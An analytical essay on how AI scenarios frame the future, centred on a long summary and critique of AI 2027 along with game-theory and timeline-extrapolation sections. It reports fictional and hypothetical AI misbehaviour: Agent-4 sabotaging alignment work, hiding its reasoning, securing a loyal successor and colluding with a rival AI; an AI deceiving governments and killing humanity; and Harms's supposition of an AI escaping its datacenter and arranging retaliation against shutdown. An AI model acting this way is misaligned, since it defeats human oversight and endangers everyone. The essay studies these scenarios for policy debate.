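# How published AI scenarios frame the future: choices, trends and open possibilities

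## What a scenario is and what it means to frame the future

A scenario is a connected account of how the future could unfold from the present, written alone or as part of a set. Armies, oil companies, climate scientists and governments write scenarios when a decision depends on events they cannot foresee. Since 2023, several institutes and public bodies have written scenarios about how capable advanced AI may become, who will control it, and how it will affect work, security and politics.

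These accounts disagree about what will happen, and they also differ in their framing, meaning how they present the future. Some present it as depending on someone's decision, some as the result of forces already at work, and some as unsettled. Two authors can expect the same machines in the same year and still frame them differently.

### Scenarios, forecasts, plans and fiction

Futures researchers have complained for decades that nobody agrees on what a scenario is. Spaniol and Rowland (2018) tested this in *Defining scenario* by searching the literature for the phrases "a scenario is" and "scenarios are". They kept 77 definitions from 405 hits and counted the words in them. "Future" appeared 85 times, "description" 28, "possible" 26, "plausible" 19 and "story" 18. They used clusters of such words to build a composite definition, in which a scenario concerns the future, deals with forces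 outside its users' control, is possible and plausible, takes the form of a narrative, and belongs to a set whose members differ in some meaningful way. This probably overstates the agreement a little, because most of the texts came from one school, intuitive logics, which builds scenarios in group discussion and values plausibility over probability.

Parts of the composite definition fit AI scenarios badly. Some of the best-known AI scenarios are single stories, and they give a lot of room to decisions by governments and companies, which readers in those organizations have some control over. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) defines a scenario more loosely, as an account of a situation that might arise, linked to current events and decisions. That link is worth keeping in the definition because a picture of the world in 2040 that doesn't show how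 we get there from today gives critics no steps to dispute.

A point forecast gives a value and a date, so anyone can score it afterwards, whereas a scenario gives a chain of causes. Each detail an author adds to a scenario makes the story easier to picture but makes that exact story less likely to come true. Pierre Wack, who directed scenario work at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, wrote in *Scenarios* (1985) that forecasts are often reasonably accurate, because tomorrow tends to resemble today, but that they fail at the turning points where planners need them most. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median of five prominent forecasts was that the US economy would grow by 2.1 percent in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8 percent.

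The line between scenarios and forecasts is unclear. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) counts some predictive work as scenarios because many practitioners do, but concedes that early scenario writers would not have done so.

A plan starts from an intention. In backcasting, for example, the planner takes a desired outcome and works back to what has to happen first. *Anticipating futures* (Townend, Baden and colleagues, 2025) cautions that setting out what needs doing is separate from finding out whether anyone can do it. A scenario also has to address whether anyone can do it, because rivals, voters and suppliers respond within the story. Plans and scenarios can overlap. The AI Futures Project wrote its recommendation, *AI 2040: Plan A*, as a scenario and considers it plausible enough to aim for.

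Scenarios, like fiction, describe invented events. The main difference is that scenario writers accept criticism for misleading readers about the future. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) points out that novelists and screenwriters face little such criticism, have to entertain, and tend to give AI a body because a robot is easier to film than an algorithm. *The Use of Scenarios*, from the American strategist Herman Kahn's Hudson Institute, says that a plausible scenario must begin from some reasonable version of the present and that its characters must behave as decision-makers are likely to behave. It also warns against considering only the most probable situations, because history regularly produces sequences that observers would have found implausible.

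### From nuclear war to the oil market

The word "scenario" comes from Italian commedia dell'arte, where it meant an outline of the plot with instructions for the people backstage. Hollywood also used the term before it switched to "screenplay". Kahn borrowed it at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the US military, for his hypothetical accounts of how wars might start and escalate. In 1967 he led an exercise at the Hudson Institute in which Wack and Ted Newland, both planners at Shell, took part. Shell then relied on a planning system that looked six years ahead and assumed that things would continue as before. Wack tried an alternative for Shell's French company, combining two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful, and whether France would loosen its rules on oil. The four resulting scenarios gave little help with decisions. He found it more useful to separate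 what was predetermined from what was uncertain. For example, once heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, a flood downstream is predetermined, and one can work out when it will reach each city. Shell began trying out scenario planning in 1971 and recommended it throughout the group in 1973, the year of the oil crisis. According to Wack's account, the method prepared managers for the crisis but not for its timing.

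*Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a critical history that draws on Shell's scenario archives, treats part of that reputation as myth. According to this history, Shell also used scenarios to shape what others expected of oil, at a time when the oil-exporting countries and the environmental movement were both stressing that resources are limited. Shell gave its first set of scenarios to policymakers in Britain and the United States to alert them to the exporters' growing power. Scenarios can evidently be used to think and to persuade at the same time, which is one reason to examine how they frame the future.

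### Three questions about the future

Börjeson and colleagues sort scenarios by what the user wants to know. Predictive scenarios answer the question "what will happen?", explorative ones "what can happen?", and normative ones "how can a specific target be reached?" Each type has two subtypes, listed in FoAM's *Scenario methods*.

- Predictive scenarios are either forecasts, which follow the likely development, or what-if scenarios, which follow from some specified event. An estimate of AI's effect on wages if chip exports stopped next year would be a what-if scenario.
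- Explorative scenarios are external when they deal with forces that the user cannot control, and strategic when they include what the user might do.
- Normative scenarios are preserving when adjustments to present arrangements would be enough to reach the target, and transforming when the arrangements themselves have to change.

The typology belongs to an older tradition of dividing futures into the probable, the possible and the preferable. Börjeson and colleagues note that one study can contain several types of scenario.

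The typology is useful, but it classifies scenarios by purpose, which does not determine how a text is framed. A ministry may ask what can happen and receive a story that heads towards a single outcome from the first page. An author who wants to recommend a policy may write about a decision, or may describe a bad trend and let readers draw their own conclusion.

### Choice, trend and open framing

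In a choice framing, the future depends on a decision between a few named alternatives. A reader should be able to tell which person or institution decides, what the options are, and what follows from each. Kahn's institute was already thinking of scenarios this way when it recommended them for finding "the branching points dependent upon critical choices".

In a trend framing, the future follows from forces already at work, such as competition, falling costs or growing computing power, unless something stops them. Individual people matter mainly because they carry these forces forward. Wack's flood on the Ganges is a pure example of this framing.

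An open framing presents several possible futures and does not treat any of them as the expected one. It usually lists what is left undetermined as critical uncertainties, which are factors that the authors judge both important and hard to predict.

An invented event can show the difference. Suppose an AI system automates most AI research. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, sets a threshold for a similar event in its scenarios, which is reached when AI agents can speed up the whole process of AI research and development at least threefold. The three short versions below use the same company and date.

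As a choice:

> In March 2029 a company's AI system takes over most of its research. The directors can let the system build its successor at once and keep their lead over a rival, or they can stop for six months while outside inspectors examine the system. They choose to stop, by one vote. The inspectors find a fault that the successor would have inherited. If one director had voted the other way, the company would have released the successor with that fault by autumn.

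As a trend:

> By March 2029 a company's AI system does most of its research. Each model has taken on a little more of the work than the last, because this was cheaper than hiring and competitors were doing the same. Staff approve results they no longer have time to check. New models now arrive every four months instead of every twelve. One rival slows down to test its system more carefully, loses its customers, and speeds up again.

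As an open set:

> In March 2029 a company's AI system takes over most of its research. In one future, discoveries multiply and the company is years ahead of its competitors by 2031. In another, the experiments need more chips than the world can make, and the gain fades. In a third, the methods leak and a dozen firms have them within months. Nobody in 2029 knows whether there will be enough chips or how long the methods will stay secret.

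The choice version depends almost entirely on the directors' vote, which is its branch point, the moment at which a narrative divides into different outcomes. The trend version also contains a decision, the rival's decision to slow down, but it is included to show that such decisions do not last under market pressure. In the open version, the futures differ in chips and secrecy, and no character chooses between them.

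Choice and open framings are the easiest to confuse, since both can involve more than one future. They differ in what makes the futures diverge. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British policymakers, combines six critical uncertainties, among them how fast AI improves and how far nations cooperate, into five futures. It leaves out any policy intervention by the UK government so that officials can test policies against each future. The framing is open because no decision by those officials separates one future from another. A single story can have a choice framing if its course visibly depends on a decision. In *AI 2040*, superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, would have arrived in 2030 without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments.

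Long documents can also change framing partway. A scenario may follow a single trend for fifty pages and then end with more than one possible path. The test questions then work better on individual passages than on the whole document.

The division into choice, trend and open framing is an analytic scheme, not a standard instrument. It draws on the probable, possible and preferable futures of the older typologies, and on the contrast in the Hudson Institute's *Choosing a Perspective on the Future* between extrapolating from the present and starting from a goal. Recent coding schemes are similar but not identical. *Let's Talk Futures* (2025), a review of research on human-computer interaction, separates normative, explorative and predictive stances and also asks how open the view of the future is. One question in *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) is whether a text depicts AI development as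 inevitable or leaves room for human agency. The value of the categories used here therefore depends on how well they sort real documents.

### The main documents

Most of the documents come from three bodies. The AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, published *AI 2027* and then, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. TIMEWELL's *AI 2040 forecast explained* describes that proposal as a year-by-year account accompanied by outlines of four rival plans. The Government Office for Science, which advises the British government, produced the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* and then a 2026 update. The Centre for Future Generations published its set of scenarios in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025).

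| Document | Author body | Date | Number of futures | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | AI Futures Project | April 2025 | One story with two endings | 2025 to about 2030 |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | AI Futures Project | July 2026 | One recommended course, four others in outline | 2027 to 2040 |
| *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* | Government Office for Science | Written 2023, published April 2025 | Five | To 2030 |
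| *AI Scenarios 2030* | Government Office for Science | June 2026 | Five | To 2030 |
| *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* | Centre for Future Generations (Özcan and colleagues) | July 2025 | Five | Onward from April 2025, the cutoff for its content |

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, also has its own set of AI scenarios. Another body of work covers gradual disempowerment, the thesis that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state in small steps, without any AI system seizing power. This work is more an argument about a process than a story with dates, and it comes the closest in the field to describing the future purely as a trend.

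## The future as a choice between alternatives

A choice framing needs a branch point, a decision-maker, and a few options with their outcomes. It also depends on the list of options being complete, a claim that authors rarely state. The invented story about the company directors, for example, leaves out the options of asking the rival to stop as well or letting the work continue with inspectors in the room. Someone who accepts that the directors must either go ahead or stop for six months has already accepted part of the argument.

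### How a dilemma works

With two options, a choice framing has the shape of an argument that logicians call a dilemma:

- A or B.
- If A, then C.
- If B, then D.
- Therefore, C or D.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. The critic can deny that A and B are the only options, which traditional logic calls going between the horns. Or they can deny that C follows from A, or that D follows from B, which is called taking the dilemma by the horns.

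Defining B as the absence of A makes the first premise safe but tends to weaken another. "Either the company stops or it doesn't" is true whatever happens. But "stops" then covers a pause of a week, a pause until two governments sign a treaty, and a switch from one model to another, which are unlikely to all lead to the same outcome. Narrowing the option to "stops for six months while inspectors examine the system" makes the outcome easier to believe, but leaves gaps in the list of options again.

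AI scenarios that frame the future as a choice more often have one good outcome and one bad one than the two bad outcomes of a dilemma. Readers therefore come away with a preference, even if the author recommends nothing. The characters making the choice don't know how each option will turn out, however, and may well face a dilemma.

### The road to the vote in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can do AI research. By early 2026 its model Agent-1 makes the company's algorithms improve 50 percent faster than they would without AI. China has only about 12 percent of the world's computing power for AI, so in mid-2026 it begins merging its AI companies' research, and in February 2027 its spies steal OpenBrain's Agent-2. In March OpenBrain runs 200,000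 copies of Agent-3, which programs better than any human. Agent-3 can reason in long strings of numbers that people can't read, instead of writing its reasoning in English. By September 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are working at about 50 times human speed, and OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks and gave much less weight to honesty. Outside a narrow range of questions, the training process could not distinguish honest answers from those that only looked honest. As a result, Agent-4's goals are to succeed at tasks and push AI research forward, and it treats everything else as an annoying constraint. It plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to Agent-4.

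OpenBrain's researchers then find clues. When they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been putting effort into doing them badly. Probes of its internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and AI takeover during unrelated work. Neither finding is proof, because strange results are common in AI research and the probes give false alarms. The researchers write a memo, and in October a whistleblower leaks it to the *New York Times*. After a public outcry, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials.

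The worried researchers ask this committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. At OpenBrain's current speed, a two-month lead equals several years of progress at the old pace. As a compromise, the chief executive suggests more safety training and closer monitoring for Agent-4 while work continues at almost full speed. Opponents of a slowdown also mention sabotaging the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, and negotiating a last-minute treaty, but they consider both extreme and unlikely.

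The characters are aware of at least four options just before the story reduces them to two. They also face a dilemma, because they may lose control to an AI if they continue and may lose the race to China if they stop. The reader sees the choice differently, because one of the endings turns out well.

Up to this point, the story mostly frames events as a trend. The President considers nationalizing OpenBrain but doesn't. The company's safety team raises concerns, and the company patches the symptoms. Competition and faster research drive events until October 2027, when the committee gets a real chance to change course. Even this chance depends on luck. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues call it very plausible that nobody would catch a system like Agent-4 scheming, in which case there would be no memo and the committee would have nothing to vote on.

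### Two votes of six to four

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain retrains it a little, the warning signs disappear, and by November Agent-4 has built Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests. China, now three months behind and frightened by its researchers' warnings about misalignment, offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development. The American President turns down the offer because his side is winning. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials. During 2028 both countries let AI systems run special economic zones where robots build factories and weapons. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace agreement under which a shared successor, Consensus-1, replaces them both. The governments believe Consensus-1 will serve their nations, but it works for the two AIs. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost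 everyone with biological weapons.

In the slowdown ending, the vote is also 6–4, but in favor of slowing down and reassessing. Two members have changed sides because of public pressure and fear. The company first cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate. It brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies about their past work and catch them telling contradictory lies. Agent-4 is shut down as a result. Its replacement, Safer-1, speeds up research 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, but it reasons in English, so people can read its plans. Safer-1 is also misaligned. The researchers try many training methods, read the resulting models' thoughts to see what went wrong, and by January 2028 have an aligned model, Safer-2.

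Meanwhile the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028 with Safer-4. DeepCent's AI is still misaligned, and it secretly offers to betray China for a share of the resources in space. By 2030 poverty is disappearing, a bloodless coup has led to elections in China, and a world government operates under obvious American control.

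This ending is good mainly by comparison. A committee of ten to twenty executives and officials controls the most powerful AI in the world. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider it plausible that the members will give up this power, but also that they will keep it permanently.

Both endings have an arms race, robot factories, and a treaty that the AIs negotiate between themselves and enforce with a jointly designed successor. The main difference is that the American AI is aligned in only one of them. The committee's vote to slow down gives researchers a few months to align it, but their method still has to work. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, the co-author who rewrote the scenario in a livelier style, calls the way AIs communicate pivotal, since the AIs in the misaligned branch stop reasoning in English. Slowing down therefore keeps people in control only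 if the technical work also succeeds, which the committee cannot decide.

The vote to race doesn't make the outcome inevitable either. China's offer in November is a second chance to stop, and December 2027 is the last month in the story when people could plausibly have kept control. A different reply from the President might have produced a third ending.

### Why there is a second ending

*AI 2027* was written one period at a time, by asking what would happen next, and was restarted from the beginning many times. According to its website, the scenario drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people, and its authors weren't aiming for any particular ending. This process produced the race ending. They then went back to the committee's decision and wrote a different ending, starting from roughly the same premises, to describe what they thought would most likely leave humans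 in control.

The authors wrote the first branch by working forward from the present. For the second, they fixed the outcome and looked for the most believable way to get there, which is close to backcasting. Readers see the two endings side by side with identical vote counts and could easily take them for equally likely results of one procedure, but the authors considered the race ending more likely.

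Eli Lifland, another co-author, gave several reasons for the second ending in episode 50 (2026) of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. The team wanted to show what success might look like and which decisions would separate it from failure. They were also a bit worried that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were, and they wanted to reach a wider range of readers.

Lifland and his coauthors tried for a while to write a good ending that would still work if alignment took longer than two or three months to solve. Lifland said they couldn't make it realistic because the geopolitical assumptions it needed were so hard to justify, and he found this a valuable result. Their failure is some evidence that a long slowdown would be difficult to bring about, but we would also expect it if their view of the US and Chinese governments was too rigid.

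*AI 2027* explicitly rejects the idea that its two endings are the only possible ones. The introduction describes the scenario as one of many possible futures, and a note at the branch point mentions that the authors explored many other branches and invites readers to write their own. Readers who reach the two buttons at the bottom of the page may still assume that they lead to the only possible outcomes.

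### The ending in which China wins

*LessDoom*, a response published the day after *AI 2027*, accepts the general timeline but predicts that most people will ignore the disclaimers and read the document as a policy endorsement, because one ending leads to abundance and democracy and the other to everyone's death. Its main complaint is that neither ending shows Chinese labs winning. The reason for American labs not to slow down is that doing so would make that outcome more likely.

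This objection mostly concerns where slowing down might lead. The committee still has only two options, to continue or to slow down. The objection is also partly wrong about the story, because the slowdown ending does show OpenBrain losing its lead. By December 2027 its AI and DeepCent's are about equally capable. OpenBrain then pulls ahead again because it has five times as much computing power. AIs now do all the research on both sides, so brilliant Chinese engineers can no longer make up for a shortage of chips. By February 2028 OpenBrain's AI multiplies the speed of research by 200 and DeepCent's by 150. American cyberattacks are also slowing the Chinese project by 40 percent.

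The United States therefore loses its lead in the story but never loses the race. The missing ending would require a specific change to the plot. For example, the trailing American companies could fight the takeover of their computing power in court, instead of cooperating as their leaders do in *AI 2027*. Or DeepCent could find a better algorithm during the two months when OpenBrain is rebuilding. Neither change seems far-fetched, so *LessDoom* has identified a real gap, though a narrower one than it suggests.

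The outcome of a Chinese victory also depends on whether the winning AI is aligned. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent's model is misaligned, and DeepCent has less expertise for fixing it than OpenBrain had before the vote. If DeepCent won with that model, the result would resemble the race ending, with a Chinese company in OpenBrain's place. A world under Chinese control requires an AI that obeys the Chinese government. *LessDoom* presents this as more plausible because it rates the risk of misalignment lower.

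Its second objection is to the claim that racing leads to extinction. In the race ending, all the most advanced AIs are identical, share a memory that people can't read, and work on the same problem, while nobody else has an AI of the same generation. The essay argues that if companies built varied AIs, some of the AIs could watch the others and report to people. A misaligned AI would then have to go unnoticed by all the others or persuade them to help, and the essay assumes that they would help only if they were misaligned in the same way.

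*AI 2027* depicts the opposite. Its American and Chinese AIs have different goals, and they strike a bargain at humanity's expense because each would rather take a share than fight. Variety helps only if at least one of the capable AIs sides with people, or if the AIs can't make reliable agreements with one another. The slowdown ending gives the essay some support, though, because the humans begin to win when they stop the copies of Agent-4 from coordinating. The AI Futures Project itself relaxes one of these assumptions in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), where OpenBrain has two strong American competitors only one month behind.

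### Miracles in the slowdown ending

The other main criticism comes from Max Harms, who is more pessimistic than the authors. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, but he speaks only for himself in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*. He admires the scenario but considers the race ending the only realistic path in it, and writes that the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles".

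Harms first doubts that the committee could shut Agent-4 down at all. A system that capable would foresee the vote, partly because it would have read *AI 2027*. He expects it to copy itself out of the company's datacenters beforehand and set up retaliation in case anyone switches it off. He also doubts that Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would take misalignment seriously enough. He thinks leaders who are used to managing people would ask for better oversight, when the problem requires a different kind of mind.

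The researchers in the story repair the models by reading their thoughts, discarding the training methods that produced bad thoughts, and trying again. Harms warns that selecting hard for agents that seem safe may produce agents that are good at seeming safe. He also thinks the story overrates people's ability to coordinate. In his view, if one country rolled back its models, the other would overtake it, and if both paused, enthusiasts would take the models to a third country. He thinks only a global moratorium is likely to work, and he considers that extremely hard to achieve.

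Harms denies that slowing down leads to safety, and he adds an option that the committee never votes on. If he is right, either vote probably ends in disaster, and the committee's decision matters much less. The more a good branch depends on luck, the closer the whole document comes to presenting the future as a trend, with a hopeful alternative added.

*AI 2027* had already addressed this in a footnote, which says that escaping would do Agent-4 more harm than good, mainly because someone would probably notice eventually. The footnote adds that this could be wrong, for instance if race pressure made the punishment mild or if Agent-4 had trouble making its successor loyal. In the forum discussion of *Thoughts on AI 2027*, one commenter argues that people would crack down much harder on an AI that had tried to escape than on one that had lied about its research, and that escaped copies would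 fall behind any competitor with a datacenter. These arguments answer the claim that Agent-4 would certainly escape, but they don't show that it would stay. The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario lists the shutdown of Agent-4 as one of its two main departures from *AI 2027*.

Kokotajlo and colleagues admit in an appendix that the slowdown ending makes optimistic technical assumptions. They describe it as their best guess at how people might muddle through with luck, rude awakenings, hard technical work and "virtuous people winning power struggles". Lifland agreed on the AXRP podcast that humanity gets luckier in this ending than it should. He said the characters can't be very confident that their AI is aligned, because the race leaves them too little time to check. Harms and Kokotajlo's team disagree about how much luck is involved, and neither side gives a probability.

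The disclaimers also cover recommendations. A note on the *AI 2027* website, titled "The slowdown ending is not a recommendation", rejects many of the choices in both branches but adds that slowing down is better than racing. *AI 2027* therefore recommends one of the committee's two options, but not the story that follows from it. Another footnote, which a commenter quotes in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, denies that the scenario mixes prediction and recommendation in the hope of a self-fulfilling prophecy. The team's actual recommendation came later, in *AI 2040: Plan A*.

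These statements are consistent, but they are hard to take in together. A reader has to approve of the vote, disapprove of much of what the winners do next, and remember that the happy result is partly luck. *LessDoom* is probably right that many readers won't manage this, though it offers no evidence about actual readers.

### When the outcome depends on a rival

China has a decision to make too, but the argument before the Oversight Committee treats its behavior as fixed and concludes that China will take the lead if America slows down. This makes the decision a forced choice, where the outcome depends on one decision-maker's choice and the circumstances, rather than a strategic dilemma, where it also depends on a rival's choice. If each side has two options, there are four possible outcomes, and a story with two endings can show at most two of them.

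The difference is clearer in a small game where the United States and China each either slow down or race, without knowing the other's decision in advance. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for each country, with the United States first.

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States slows | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China slows, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. Racing is better in both cases, so game theorists call it a dominant strategy. China faces the same payoffs, so both countries race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust doesn't solve it, because a country that is certain its rival will slow down still gets more by racing.

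The first game leaves out the possibility that racing produces an AI which harms everyone. Suppose that this danger costs both countries 2 points whenever at least one of them races:

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States slows | 3, 3 | -1, 2 |
| United States races | 2, -1 | 0, 0 |

If China slows, the United States now gets 3 by slowing and only 2 by racing. If China races, the United States still does better by racing, which gets it 0 rather than -1. Each country does best by copying the other, so both slowing and both racing are stable, and the trap has become a coordination problem.

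In this second game, each side's better choice depends on the probability p it assigns to the other slowing down. Slowing is worth 3p - (1 - p), or 4p - 1, on average, and racing is worth 2p, so slowing is better when p is above one half. By the same calculation, for a shared loss of any size L, slowing is better when p × L is greater than 1. With a loss of 5, the break-even point is a 20 percent chance that the rival slows. With a loss of 1 or less, slowing is not the better choice even if a side is certain that its rival will slow.

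The assumed size of the shared loss thus determines whether a scenario describes an unavoidable race or two governments that could stop if they trusted each other. It also affects what a treaty must include. In the coordination problem, inspections might be enough, since each country wants to slow down once it knows that the other will. In the prisoner's dilemma, a treaty also needs penalties that make cheating worse for a country than complying.

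*LessDoom* argues as if the two countries were in the first game. An unsigned comment below the essay replies that if one country slows down, the other has room to slow down too, and that an unaligned AI kills everyone whichever country builds it. The first point is true only if the shared loss described in the second is large enough.

*AI 2027* could describe either a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination problem. When OpenBrain slows down, DeepCent rushes ahead, even though it suspects that its own model is misaligned. That looks like a prisoner's dilemma. But China also wants a mutual slowdown in both branches. In December 2027 of the slowdown ending, diplomats discuss a pause, a joint international project and a regulatory body. The talks fail because neither country wants to be seen giving in and neither is convinced that the technology for checking compliance can guarantee the other's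 honesty. Two countries in a coordination problem would behave in much the same way. China's wish for an agreement doesn't show which game the countries are in, since in both games they prefer slowing together to racing together.

The remaining numbers are also open to dispute. Inference Magazine's review of the scenario, also titled *AI 2027*, says the idea of an arms race rests on two assumptions. The first is that a small lead before AI takes over AI research becomes a huge lead afterwards, and the second is that a huge lead gives one country a decisive advantage over all others. The review doubts both. It expects automated programmers to speed up research by between 20 percent and a factor of three, rather than the scenario's factor of about five, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments that need scarce computing power. It also argues that new weapons would have to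 overcome existing nuclear deterrence, and that the prospect of a decisive advantage would alarm great powers, whereas the committee in the story is "jubilant". If the review is right, the 4 for racing alone is too high and the 1 for falling behind is too low. Lowering the 4 to below 3 would turn the first game into a coordination problem even without any danger from misaligned AI. The review accepts, however, that merely believing in a decisive advantage could set off a race.

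The second game also assumes that one country racing is as dangerous as two. If a second racer adds to the danger, so that the loss is 2 when one country races and 4 when both do, then a country whose rival races gets -2 by racing and -1 by slowing. Slowing is then better whatever the rival does. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* comes closest to this version, because American caution saves people even though China never slows down. Harms's call for a global moratorium fits the version in which a single racer is enough to ruin everyone. The two disagree about whether one careful country can make the world safer by itself, which the committee would have needed to know before it voted.

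## The future as a continuation of trends

*AI 2027* frames the future as a continuation of trends until the committee votes in October 2027. This kind of framing starts from something that already exists, such as a measured series (the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete) or a standing incentive (the money a company saves by replacing an employee with software). The author then needs a rule for extending it into the future. The framing also includes a default outcome, which happens without anyone choosing it.

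Quantitative extrapolation extends a trend with a formula, so two people who start from the same data and get different dates can find out why. Incentive-driven drift assumes that people and organizations will keep responding to an incentive as they do now. It usually predicts only a direction, which is harder to refute than the date an extrapolation produces.

### Straight lines on a graph

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) was the best-known extrapolation of its time. In this book-length essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, claimed that by 2027 AI models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He wrote that this required only "believing in straight lines on a graph", not science fiction.

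Aschenbrenner's trend lines show effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train a model with the efficiency of its algorithms. An algorithm that gets the same result from half the computing power doubles effective compute. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) gives the calculation as half an order of magnitude a year from extra computing power and another half from better algorithms. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so each half multiplies effective compute by about 3.2, and together they multiply it by ten. Over five years, that gives a factor of 100,000, roughly what Aschenbrenner expected between GPT-4 and 2027. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", which means removing obstacles to a model using its abilities, for example by letting it reason step by step before it answers.

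The straight lines show only the growth in inputs to the models. To predict a working AI researcher, Aschenbrenner also assumed that the next 100,000-fold increase in those inputs would improve ability as much as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 did. This second trend is much less exact, because nobody measures such improvements in a unit that also applies to jobs. Within two months of the essay's publication, Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that its predicted date rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

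*Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rated three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction, that open-source models would fade, depended on what companies would decide to publish, which no one could predict from growth curves.

### The arithmetic of doubling

The AI Futures Project's forecasts use a more direct measure of ability, the time horizon. METR, an independent group that assesses AI risk, gives software tasks to AI systems and records how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given reliability, such as 80 percent. METR found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

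A date then depends on how many doublings are still to come and how long each one takes. In an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a milestone is ten doublings away, a factor of 1,024, and that the first doubling takes six months. If they all take six months, the milestone is 60 months away. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, they last 6 months, 5.4 months, 4.86 months and so on, and the total is

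6 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 39 months.

If each takes 10 percent more time, the total is about 96 months.

The shrinking doublings never take more than 6 / 0.1 = 60 months in total, however many there are. Under this rule the time horizon therefore becomes infinite at month 60, when the constant rule has produced only its tenth doubling. No real measurement can follow such a curve indefinitely, so a forecaster who uses it also has to judge how long it will hold.

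In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) used these rules in one of the models behind *AI 2027* to estimate when an AI company would have a superhuman coder, a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. In March 2025 the best model had an 80 percent time horizon of 15 minutes. They estimated that this horizon was then doubling every 4.5 months, a compromise between the seven months since 2019 and the three and a half months since 2024. Lifland gave a 45 percent chance that doublings would stay equally long, 45 percent that each would take 10 percent less time than the last, and 10 percent that each would take 10 percent more. Lifland's median estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder needs was ten years of work, and Jurkovic's was a month and a half.

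A simplified calculation with these medians, which leaves out their allowances for cost, speed and help from AI, shows how much the rule matters:

| Horizon required | Doublings from 15 minutes | Doublings stay at 4.5 months | Each takes 10 percent less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work (Jurkovic) | About 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work (Lifland) | About 16 | 73 months | 37 months |

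The two forecasters disagree about the required horizon, which puts their dates more than two years apart if doubling times stay constant and eight months apart if they shrink. With shrinking doubling times, the trend reaches any horizon within 45 months, by December 2028. Anyone who accepts that doubling times shrink must therefore accept an early date, almost regardless of what they think a superhuman coder must be able to do.

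The evidence for that rule was thin, since only a few data points showed faster doublings since 2024. Lifland and Jurkovic also argued that a person needs to learn less to go from one-month to two-month projects than from one-day to two-day ones, but they were unsure whether this holds for AI. In May 2025, after criticism, Lifland revised the model and his median moved from 2027 to 2029, with an 80 percent interval from 2026 to 2052. A later note on the page says that the forecast relies heavily on intuition because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

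Estimates of AI's time horizon also depend on which tasks are measured. Compared with METR's tasks, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates a time horizon around 20 times longer on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check, and two or three times shorter on randomly selected work inside AI companies. A factor of 20 is a little over four doublings, or about a year and a half at 4.5 months each. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google released on their own use of AI. He finds that between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed with 80 percent success grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's series would predict. If he is right, METR's trend can continue while progress on the real tasks people want to forecast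 falls behind it.

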